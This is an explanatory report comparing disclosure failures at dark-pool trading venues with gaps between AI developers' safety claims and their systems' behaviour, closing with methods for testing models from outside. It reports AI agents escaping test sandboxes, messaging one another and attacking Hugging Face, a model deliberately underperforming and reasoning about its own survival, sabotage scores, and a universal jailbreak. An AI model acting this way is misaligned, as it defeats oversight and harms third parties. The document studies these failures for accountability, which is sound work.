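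Traders can also use venues that never file Form ATS-N. ATSs' share of US stock volume fell from 16% in 2014 to 11% in 2023, while the share of other off-exchange venues rose from 21% to 33%. By 2023 the form therefore covered about a quarter of off-exchange trading. Topbas and Ye think that the penalties of 2014 to 2016 contributed to this shift by damaging investors' trust in ATSs, and that the volume rules may have contributed too.

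### What Liquidnet described and what it did

Liquidnet settled with the SEC in 2014 for letting a sales unit see members' trading information. It settled again on 10 January 2025, and this time the SEC could compare the firm's practices with its public forms. Liquidnet ran two venues for stocks, each with a public Form ATS-N, and one for bonds, which still used the confidential Form ATS. The 2025 order covers roughly 2019 to 2024. Liquidnet neither admitted nor denied the findings.

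In its public forms, Liquidnet described a procedure for employees who wanted access to an application containing subscribers' confidential data. The employee's manager had to approve the request in advance, explain in writing why the access would not harm subscribers, and confirm that the firm had told customers about that type of access. Supervisors had to certify every month that their unit was using customer data in line with company policy. The SEC found that managers did not provide the explanations and supervisors did not make the certifications.

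Liquidnet also stated in the forms that it had "username and password controls" on trading information. Technology staff tested software on copies of the previous day's orders and trades. Until spring 2024, they opened these copies with generic log-ins shared by several people. The log-ins had usernames and passwords, so the statement was literally true, but the firm could not control which employees used them. Staff also saved logs of confidential information in a shared folder with no password.

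Other employees had more access than Liquidnet had disclosed. Under its published trading rules, sales staff could generally see matched trades only in their own region or for subscribers they personally covered. But some staff outside the United States could see trades in US shares by subscribers they did not cover, until the firm removed that access in October 2023. Business development staff and a trading desk that handled client orders saw matches and trades during the day, although the forms described more limited access.

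One failure concerned Liquidnet's Transparency Working Group, a committee that was supposed to advise on how customer data was protected and used, and to make sure the company told subscribers which employees could see their information. Liquidnet cited the group in sales materials and in answers to customers' questions. It also stated in its security policy that the group would review any new use of customer data that the trading rules did not already allow.

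TP ICAP, a London financial firm, bought Liquidnet in March 2021. Staff left, and the working group disbanded around September 2021, but Liquidnet kept describing it to customers. TP ICAP's internal auditors discovered both facts nearly two years later. Liquidnet re-established the group in summer 2023 at the earliest.

A customer had almost no chance of noticing this, because the group's work was internal and its absence did not change the price or speed of any trade. An internal auditor could have found out just by asking for the minutes of the last meeting or the names of the members.

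The SEC attributed the false statements to negligence and did not find that Liquidnet had intended to deceive anyone. It noted that the firm's communications and other documents did not indicate that staff had improperly shared confidential information outside the company. Subscribers lacked the protection they had been told they had, but they are not known to have lost a specific sum of money. The SEC considered the statements material partly because subscribers kept asking about the subject.

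Liquidnet was required to correct its forms promptly once it discovered they were inaccurate, and to give 30 days' notice before granting staff new kinds of access, but it did neither in these instances. The SEC announced its findings between five and six years after the inaccuracies began. The median delay in the earlier cases was five years and four months, so the public form did not make discovery noticeably faster here.

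The order also allows a rough comparison between public and confidential disclosure within one company. Liquidnet's public stock forms were inaccurate, and so was the confidential form for its bond venue. The bond form did not disclose, for example, that employees in marketing and investor relations could see subscribers' trading information. One company can't settle whether publication improves accuracy, but it did not keep Liquidnet's stock forms accurate.

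The case also concerned certificates of compliance. US rules require a broker to stop a customer's orders from exceeding a credit limit suited to that customer. Liquidnet nearly always set the limit for its stock venues at $1 billion, whatever the customer's finances. Its systems did not add up a customer's orders, so a customer that had already traded $900 million could place another order for $125 million and go over the limit. Liquidnet knew about the problem by 2020 at the latest but did not fix it until early 2023. Its chief executive signed certificates in 2020 and 2023 but not in 2021 or 2022. Until 2022, the firm's annual reviews did not adequately test whether the controls would block such an order, so the chief executive signed the 2020 certificate without good evidence that they would.

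Liquidnet paid $5 million for all of this, so we can't tell how much the SEC would have fined it for the false forms alone. The SEC took into account that the firm had itself reported the shared log-ins and had hired a compliance consultant. It ordered Liquidnet to correct its forms, to review how it checks that its forms, marketing and answers to customers are accurate, and to send the SEC a report on that review. The report is to stay confidential in most circumstances, so subscribers can read the corrected forms but not the evidence behind them.

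### Two related cases

The SEC's *In the Matter of tZERO ATS, LLC* (2022) concerns Form ATS, the older confidential form. tZERO ran a venue for listed stocks and for securities with blockchain features. From about December 2014 to September 2017, it shared information about waiting after-hours orders with an affiliated broker and outside firms, and did not disclose this on the form. One recipient, an Asian company, advertised the information on its website, where it promised "full transparency" and at times offered customers the venue's best prices and the orders queued behind them.

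Anyone could read that website, but only the SEC could compare it with the form. If the form had been public, a subscriber or a rival might have noticed the mismatch. Publication is best at exposing errors like this one, where the contradicting evidence is already public.

tZERO also told SEC staff in October 2019 that it had had written standards for granting access to its venue in June 2017. The SEC found that it had not had the standards the rules required. tZERO wrote them in June 2020, after enforcement staff specifically asked to see them. It paid $800,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

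Liquidnet's Canadian affiliate settled under Canadian rules in April 2026. By June 2023 it had discovered that staff of foreign affiliates could see confidential information about trading on its bond venue, and that its own staff could see information about US clients. It suspended trading in Canadian bonds at the end of August. The firm then filed a report in which it attributed the suspension to "system enhancements" and stated that "there was no 'incident'" behind it, as quoted in the Ontario Securities Commission's *Application for Enforcement Proceeding*. It told the regulator the real reason on 1 November.

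In October 2024, about 16 months after the first discovery, Liquidnet Canada found a similar problem in its stock venue and reported that one promptly. The available evidence does not show whether any unauthorised employee looked at the data. According to the Capital Markets Tribunal's *Ontario Securities Commission v Liquidnet Canada Inc* (2026), the firm admitted the breaches and agreed to pay a C$600,000 penalty and C$75,000 in costs. It also had to let an independent consultant review its practices.

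The tribunal treated the misleading report as an aggravating factor. A regulator that relies on companies to report their own faults needs those reports to be candid, and here the regulator exchanged letters with the firm for two months before learning what had happened. The Liquidnet companies also shared technology across countries. Each affiliate described its venue to its own regulator, but staff elsewhere in the group could see into the same systems.

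### Publishing results instead of descriptions

Since the SEC adopted the first version of Rule 605 in 2000, US trading venues have had to publish monthly reports on how well they execute certain orders. Every venue calculates measures such as speed, effective spread and price improvement in the same way, so a fund can compare two pools without believing either operator's account of its matching software. Topbas and Ye took their data from these reports.

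The reports had large gaps when the two economists used them. Some operators of large ATSs combined the ATS's figures with those for their other trading business, and others had no orders of the kinds the rule covered. The categories stopped at 9,999 shares per order, so the reports left out single orders for the large blocks that dark pools were invented to handle.

Monthly averages can also hide the problem a customer is looking for. On the British researchers' figures, stale prices cost only about 10 pence on £10,000 when averaged over all dark trades. A customer could easily miss a difference that small among the ordinary differences between venues, even if the operator had promised to prevent stale prices altogether. And operators prepare the reports themselves, so someone still has to check the underlying data.

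In March 2024 the SEC amended the rule in its release *Disclosure of Order Execution Information*. The amended rule requires brokers with many customers, as well as trading venues, to publish reports, and it extends the reports to some orders that customers submit outside regular trading hours. Firms originally had until December 2025 to comply, but the SEC later moved the date to 1 August 2026.

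Sufficiently detailed execution reports could have pointed to Barclays' missing New York Stock Exchange feed, but no execution report would have exposed Liquidnet's missing certifications or its disbanded committee, because neither was visible in its trades.

In June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing the trade-through rule, which stops exchanges, ATSs and dealers from trading at prices worse than the national best bid or offer (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Proposes Eliminating Equities Trade-Through Rule*, 2026). Jones Day's *From Rigid Routing to Best Execution* (2026) explains that the SEC considers today's markets fundamentally different from those of 2005, when it adopted the rule. Lyudvig's *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (2026) reports that further proposals could follow in early 2027. Without the rule, customers would have to rely more on what each venue says about how it sets prices, and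 a false description could cost them more money.

Another proposal could make the forms easier to check. In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking direct control of the consolidated audit trail, a central database in which exchanges and brokers record orders and trades, according to Traders Magazine's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). SEC staff could use such records to test parts of a Form ATS-N without waiting for a complaint, for example by looking for trades at stale prices or orders that jumped a queue in a way the operator had not described. To check the safeguards in Part II, they would still have to ask the operator for its access logs and signed certifications.

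## Where have AI developers' claims differed from what their systems did?

The SEC could order a broker to hand over records that its customers never saw. Most of the known cases about AI developers began with people who had no such power, such as reporters typing prompts, the operator of a leaderboard, and a small nonprofit that reads safety documents. The evidence is therefore weaker. One small company settled with a regulator, but the cases against the large developers rest on outside tests, disputes about the wording of a promise, and undecided lawsuits.

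The trading cases contained five kinds of gap between claims and behaviour: a control the operator did not run, an override for favoured traders, a rule only some customers knew, a hidden conflict of interest, and an outdated description. Some of the AI cases fit one of these, but others don't, mostly because a developer can be wrong about its own model in ways that a broker could not be wrong about its matching rules.

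### Scores that belonged to something else

Workado sold a program meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to a case summary by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025), the company advertised the detector as 98% accurate on all types of AI-generated text. Workado also said it had developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained only for academic writing. Independent testing on general text put its accuracy at 53%.

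A customer who submitted 100 blog posts to find out whether people had written them would have expected two wrong answers and received about 47. Tossing a coin would have given about 50 wrong answers.

Workado settled, and the FTC's final order bars the company from advertising the accuracy of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence. Because of the settlement, no court examined the 53% figure, but anyone with texts of known origin can easily repeat the test.

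Workado claimed that a number applied to all writing, when it could at best have been true of one type. This case fits none of the five kinds, since Workado did not, for example, switch off a control or favour a customer.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. In the launch announcement, which Willison reproduces, Meta wrote that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The score put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the newsletter article *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

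The experimental version of Meta's Maverick on LMArena's leaderboard differed from the version people could download. Within days, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the entry to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental version consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When LMArena ranked the ordinary version, it came below several older models. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user's post that put it in 32nd place.

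Meta replied that it experimented with many versions of Llama 4 and that the one it entered on LMArena was optimised for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, despite its headline, that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised entries and that the entry's name included "Experimental". LMArena later changed its policies.

Meta's sentence was literally true, and a careful reader could have noticed the word "experimental" but could not have known that the difference accounted for about thirty places. The closest trading parallel is Barclays' bubble chart, which also showed customers a flattering selection, although Barclays removed a trader from a chart that it said covered the top 100. It does not fall neatly under any of the five kinds.

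### xAI's restrictions on Grok

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can use it through a public account on the social network X, or privately in a chat window or app. Around the start of 2026, users were getting it to edit photos of real women and children to make them appear undressed.

xAI's first response covered only one of these routes. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on 9 January that Grok now told users on X that they needed a paid subscription to make or edit images, while the separate Grok app still let anyone generate them. On 14 January X announced technical restrictions meant to stop "the Grok account" from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothes, as Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reports.

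*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 3 February 2026) describes a series of prompts that nine Reuters reporters tried on the chatbot. Grok still made sexualised pictures of people, even when the reporters told it that the subjects had not consented, were vulnerable or would be humiliated by the pictures. But Grok's public account was "no longer producing the same flood" of such images, according to the Irish Examiner's version of the report, *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

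X's promise applied to "the Grok account", where it largely held up when the reporters checked, but someone who read only the headlines would have thought it covered all of Grok. Similarly, according to New York, Barclays' Liquidity Profiling left out orders that came through the bank's own algorithms. In both cases the control worked on one route into the system, so these are at most partial examples of a control that the company did not run.

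X and xAI did not address Reuters' questions. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* reports that Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation. Android Headlines, a trade site, reports that 35 US state attorneys general asked xAI to explain its preventive measures and that California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter.

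A second xAI case is the clearest example among the AI cases of a developer overriding its own commitment. In August 2025 the company published a safety framework in which it committed not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher responds that lying may be more dangerous in a model that acts through code.

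If the framework contained no exception for coding models, xAI measured a model against its own rule and let it through despite the result. Barclays' staff did the same when they moved a trader from bucket 0 to bucket 5. In xAI's favour, the 71.9% figure was public, so anyone could compare it with the limit, whereas Barclays' customers could see neither the trader's measured behaviour nor the change to its label.

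### What OpenAI promised for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a table of the safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. A model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target. For such a model, the table lists safeguards against misuse and against misalignment. It requires the misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", when many of OpenAI's own staff use the model.

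On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI announced in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". It had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out.

The full card describes the safeguards against misuse at length. On internal use, OpenAI wrote that it monitored its staff's sessions with the model only asynchronously, so it could not intervene while the model was working. The monitoring therefore did not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which the company argues that its protections are sufficient. OpenAI added that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for a model that also had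 long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged within days that OpenAI had broken its own framework. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the group was also accusing OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said substitute tests and the judgement of its internal Safety Advisory Group showed that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

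The critics' reading of the framework is more natural, though OpenAI's is possible. The column of required safeguards contains no condition about autonomy. OpenAI relies on the words "in conjunction with", which are in the neighbouring column, where the company explains why hacking skill is dangerous. A reader could take those words as a limit on the requirement. But a separate table already lists a misalignment report for models that have long-range autonomy and are High in any category, so the line in the first table would have added little if OpenAI had always meant to wait for autonomy.

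OpenAI also had to be right that the model lacked autonomy, and it conceded that it had no robust test for this. Its own card included some evidence of autonomy. In simulated attacks on computer networks, the company saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, observed that the model kept making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. Neither observation proves that the model met the framework's definition of autonomy, which requires carrying out something as serious as a cyberattack without human direction.

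The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. As Gallagher notes, no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model goes on sale. OpenAI described a control that it did not run if the critics are right, but if OpenAI is right, it ran the control it intended and had published a broader promise. The SEC faced the second situation when Liquidnet's staff read "complete anonymity" as covering only names, and it held the firm to the wider meaning. Unlike Liquidnet, OpenAI published the mismatch itself, on the day of the release.

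### Two more claims about the same model

An outside check mostly supported OpenAI's second claim about GPT-5.3-Codex, that internal monitoring suggested the model had a low propensity for misalignment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined a nearly final version and found low rates of covert deception, comparable to those of two earlier OpenAI models. But the model sometimes deliberately gave worse answers to questions on biology or chemistry, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its release. These results come from OpenAI's summary of Apollo's work in its own system card.

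Apollo also found that the model was much better at sabotage than its predecessors when told to attempt it. It scored 0.88 out of 1 on Apollo's sabotage tasks, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI made this kind of argument for leaving out the misalignment safeguards.

The third claim was about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI judged the remaining risk to be low enough, partly because discovering a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, "will be challenging". Britain's AI Security Institute made one in about ten hours of manual work. The jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of the forbidden requests in a set that OpenAI supplied, with up to 200 tries at each. Ten hours of expert work may be a challenge for an ordinary user,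 but not for a criminal group that wants to attack a bank. OpenAI also argued that its monitoring could still catch someone who had got past the first safeguard, which the institute's 78% figure does not measure.

### Ratings that did not appear

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the new California law. In it the company said it would assess each new model and give it a tier from one to three for each of four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which a model escapes human direction.

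The Midas Project looked for the tiers and found none. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they are missing from the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had published none of the twelve ratings, four for each release.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It said its older Preparedness Framework, under which it had assessed all these models, was the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices line up with legal requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework does not assess loss of control. A reader might find similar information on the other three risks elsewhere in the card, but there was no obvious substitute for the promised loss-of-control rating.

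Outsiders can prove only that the ratings are missing from OpenAI's published documents. It looks like the company described a control and did not run it, but it could have assigned the tiers internally and left them out of its cards.

The question in Google's case was whether existing safety evaluations still covered an updated product. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its safety framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, a spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations covered it. The spokesperson later added that Google had also run extra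 safety tests, and that the results supported the release.

Google brought out Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the Deep Think update and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, Google was pointing to a description of the old system, which is the last of the five kinds, but for seven days rather than years. The inference is plausible but unproved, because a mode that reasons for longer can raise a score a great deal without a new model. Only Google's records would show which model answered.

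### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from their sandboxes, the isolated computers where the company was testing their hacking skills, and broke into Hugging Face. According to California's complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents, copies of the models working through software tools, took part over roughly two and a half days.

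California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control, with constant oversight and in sandboxes strong enough to hold the models. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape for weeks.

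OpenAI published much of the evidence itself. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) gives dates for what the company's models did and what its staff noticed. An agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. In late May an internal team saw disallowed internet access and agents leaving messages for one another. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know what those signs meant. They fixed what they had found, and the hacking tests resumed. The agents began breaking into Hugging Face on 10 July, and OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access.

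The state and OpenAI give different accounts of which company notified the other. The state says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI says its own alert led to an investigation that connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and that it then notified Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, without knowing whose agent it was. On either account, oversight was not constant as a reader would have understood the word.

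*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also pointed to steps it had taken since July, such as publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties, and make the company surrender any profits from the alleged violations. The court has not ruled on the allegation that OpenAI misled the public. But by OpenAI's own account, the models had found ways onto the internet weeks before the company understood what was happening.

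This case doesn't fit the five kinds well. OpenAI did run a sandbox, and its staff appear to have believed that it worked, but the models found security holes in it that nobody at the company knew about. Deutsche Bank also had a control fail unintentionally, but the fault was in ordinary code that a programmer could have read, whereas reading OpenAI's test plan would not have revealed what the agents were going to do. The case fits better after late May, when one team had seen unauthorised internet access and the testing continued. From then on, any statement that the tests were isolated was out of date, as Liquidnet's description of its working group was after the group had disbanded.

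The incident also put one of OpenAI's capability ratings in doubt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts argued it showed the company's models had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework says that development of a Critical model must halt until the company has specified suitable safeguards. The July agents found and used previously unknown security holes without human help, which supports the experts' argument. But the framework's definition requires this across "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the agents had broken into two or three companies' infrastructure. Settling the matter would require OpenAI's internal test results for the model, which the company never released.

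### Computing power for safety research

OpenAI announced in 2023 that a new "superalignment" team would use 20% of the company's computing power over four years to work out how to control AI smarter than people. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that the team received 1% to 2%, on older and weaker chips, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. The Florida Attorney General's Office also accuses OpenAI of ignoring repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

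If this is true, the company mostly did not carry out a measure it had promised. But the two percentages may have different bases. A fifth of the chips that a fast-growing company had in 2023 could be a small percentage of those it had two or three years later. OpenAI's records of who used which chips would resolve this, just as ITG's trading accounts showed whether it traded for itself, but customers could not find out by using ChatGPT.

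### How often do developers keep their promises?

Individual cases can't show how common gaps are, and the systematic evidence is poor. The broadest collection from early 2026 is by the Midas Project, which reads developers' safety frameworks, compares them with what the companies publish when they release a model, asks the companies to comment, and records changes and apparent violations on a public dashboard. Gallagher draws on this work for cases against OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, and finds that companies tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model.

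That conclusion is stronger than the method allows. The Midas Project looks for broken promises and doesn't count the ones developers kept. It can also find more broken promises in a long, specific framework than in a short, vague one, because there are more to check. The group campaigns for stricter rules and judges the cases itself, although its main evidence is public and readers can check it. It can see only documents, so a company would pass if it published every rating it had promised but ignored them all.

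The opposite problem arises when a developer changes the promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its Responsible Scaling Policy's commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the policy, said the commitment had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. In the terms used for trading venues, this change is not a gap, because the new text matches what the company now does. A count of violations would not include the change, even though anyone who had relied on the old promise had lost it.

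Gallagher also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts from 30 countries. It found that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that outsiders had done little to assess whether the companies followed them.

The California suit provides one of the few figures on how much a developer discloses. The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing. It had made 27 of them public, Xinhua reports, so the public knew of about a third at most. That fraction doesn't show how serious the others were, and a minor incident, such as an agent that opened a forbidden web page and stopped, may not have deserved an announcement. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of the full set, which kept the state from sorting the incidents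 by severity.

### How the gaps came to light

The table gives five cases with known dates. Delays run from the release, announcement or incident to the first public account of the mismatch.

| Case | Start | First public account | Delay | Found through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's leaderboard entry | April 2025 | April 2025 | Days | The leaderboard's operator and users |
| Grok's image limits | 14 January 2026 | 3 February 2026 | 20 days | Reporters' prompts |
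| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | None | OpenAI's own card, then a nonprofit |
| OpenAI's missing risk tiers | June 2026 | September 2026 | About 3 months | A nonprofit comparing documents |
| Escape before the Hugging Face attack | 26 May 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 8 weeks | The victim's disclosure and OpenAI's alert |

In the trading cases, the median delay before a gap between claim and behavior surfaced was five years and four months. AI developers' gaps have surfaced much faster, but partly because the claims are recent. OpenAI published the current version of its framework in April 2025 and xAI published its honesty limit that August, so nobody could yet have discovered a five-year-old breach of either. The gaps that surface in the first weeks are also the ones that are easy to find, and by 2031 much longer delays may have emerged for claims that developers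 are making now.

AI developers publish far more about their controls than dark pools did before Form ATS-N. Anyone can compare a developer's safety framework with its system card and look for what is missing, and anyone with an account can test the system by prompting it. In the trading cases, such checks usually required an insider, an examiner or a rare expert.

Unlike the dark pool cases, the Hugging Face case came out because the system attacked a third party that had its own security staff. A company can tell something is wrong when it finds an intruder on its servers, but a dark pool subscriber who sold at a stale price had no such sign. A team inside OpenAI had seen warning signs in late May, as ITG's staff and Liquidnet's auditors had seen problems at their firms, but the people who could have acted on them did not understand their significance until July.

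Legal compulsion came faster than in the SEC's cases. California announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued less than seven weeks later. The figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI's dealings with the state, but the state says OpenAI otherwise answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. At least eight other states have sued the company over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, and its internal records could become evidence if any of these suits goes to trial.

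Two of the five kinds of gap have not turned up in the AI cases: hidden conflicts of interest and rules disclosed only to favoured customers. It took a former trader and government examiners to expose such secrets at Pipeline and UBS. Neither kind would show up in a system card or in a chatbot's answer to a prompt.

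## What can be tested from outside the company?

An outside test uses only the access an ordinary customer has. In one such test, nine reporters using a chat window found the limits of xAI's new image restrictions within three weeks. A few bad answers can refute a claim about a model's behaviour, but confirming a claim takes far more work. The results also apply only to the system that answered the tester, and other customers may be using a different one.

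### What to fix before the first prompt

Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in fewer than 1 in 100,000 answers to questions about medicines. A tester has to turn this claim into a procedure that someone else could repeat.

The tester first records the exact version, because "the chatbot" could mean the phone app, the website or the API (the connection through which other companies' software uses the model). The tester also records the settings, including the temperature (which controls how much the answers vary), the time the model has to reason, the tools it can use, and the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation). The tester then chooses a list of prompts, or a rule for drawing them from a larger collection, and writes a scoring rule that defines failure, for example as any dose above the daily maximum on the medicine's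 official label. Finally, the tester sets a threshold, the number of failures at which to reject the claim.

All of this has to happen before the tester sees any answers. Someone who runs 20 separate tests on an honest developer, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of getting at least one and could publish only that result.

If the developer has not said whose questions its figure covers, it can respond to a bad result by saying that the tester asked the wrong questions. Workado could not make this argument, because its accuracy claim covered all AI-generated text.

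### Three failures or 300,000 clean answers

If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 answers without a failure, the limit is 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the rate in the developer's claim. The tester needs about 300,000 such answers to lower the limit to the claimed 1 in 100,000.

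Refuting the claim takes a hundredth as many trials as supporting it. If the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a tester should expect 0.03 failures in 3,000 trials. The chance of three or more is about 0.03³/6, or roughly 4 in a million, so a tester who sees three can reject the claim and stop testing.

| Failures | Trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of at least this many failures at a rate of 1 in 100,000 |
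|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 100 in 100,000 | 100% |
| 0 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 300,000 | 1.6 in 100,000 | 95% |
| 1 | 3,000 | 158 in 100,000 | 3% |
| 3 | 3,000 | 258 in 100,000 | 0.0004% |

A test can easily fail to confirm a true claim. If the model's real failure rate is half the claimed one, 300,000 trials will produce 1.5 failures on average, and the chance of seeing no failures is only 22%. The tester would usually need many more trials to confirm the developer's claim.

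Short answers cost little to request. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* that 250 very short answers cost at most 4.8 cents from any of four models, so 300,000 would cost at most about $58. Judging the answers would cost more, because a person who spent a minute on each would need 5,000 hours. Tasks in which a model works for an hour with software tools would cost far more to run and to judge.

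This arithmetic assumes good prompts and correct scoring, and mistakes in either can make both kinds of result unreliable. If the tester sends 300 prompts a thousand times each, the test produces 300,000 answers but covers only 300 different prompts. A run with no failures then shows little about other prompts. If the 300 were drawn at random, the tester could conclude only that fewer than about 1% of all such prompts cause failures.

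Deliberately hard questions overstate how often a model fails in ordinary use. Three failures on trick questions would refute a claim that the model never recommends a dangerous dose, but not a claim about how often it does so on average in ordinary use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) warns that the choice of inputs biases every test of this kind. It adds that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

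An automatic scorer that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 would produce about three false failures in 3,000 trials, the same result that seemed to refute the claim. The tester can correct this in a few minutes by reading the three answers. A scorer that misses dangerous answers is harder to catch. If it misses half of them, a clean run of 300,000 trials supports an upper limit on the failure rate of 2 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. Rereading 300,000 apparently safe answers is impractical, so the tester has to measure the miss rate separately, on a collection of answers already known to be dangerous.

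### Which model is answering?

Fixing the version works only if the provider serves the model it names. Many customers reach a model through an intermediary, which may run a downloadable model on its own computers or pass requests to the developer. In either case, the intermediary could save money by substituting a cheaper model. The customer sees only an endpoint (the address to which their software sends requests) and the text that comes back.

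Asking a model its name is an unreliable way to identify it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could give at most a family name and a developer, and that a system prompt telling a model it was Meta's Llama usually changed the answer. A better test is to collect many answers from the endpoint and from a reference copy known to be genuine, then compare the two sets statistically.

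*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced the test that started much of this research. The test scores the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token, a word or piece of a word. Its statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is the average similarity between two reference answers, plus the average between two endpoint answers, minus twice the average between a reference answer and an endpoint answer. If the first two averages are both 12 matching positions out of 50 and the third is 9, the discrepancy is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. It should be close to zero if both sets of answers came from the same model.

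To decide whether 6 is too large to be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets and recalculate the figure a thousand times. If no more than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the tester concludes that the two sources differ.

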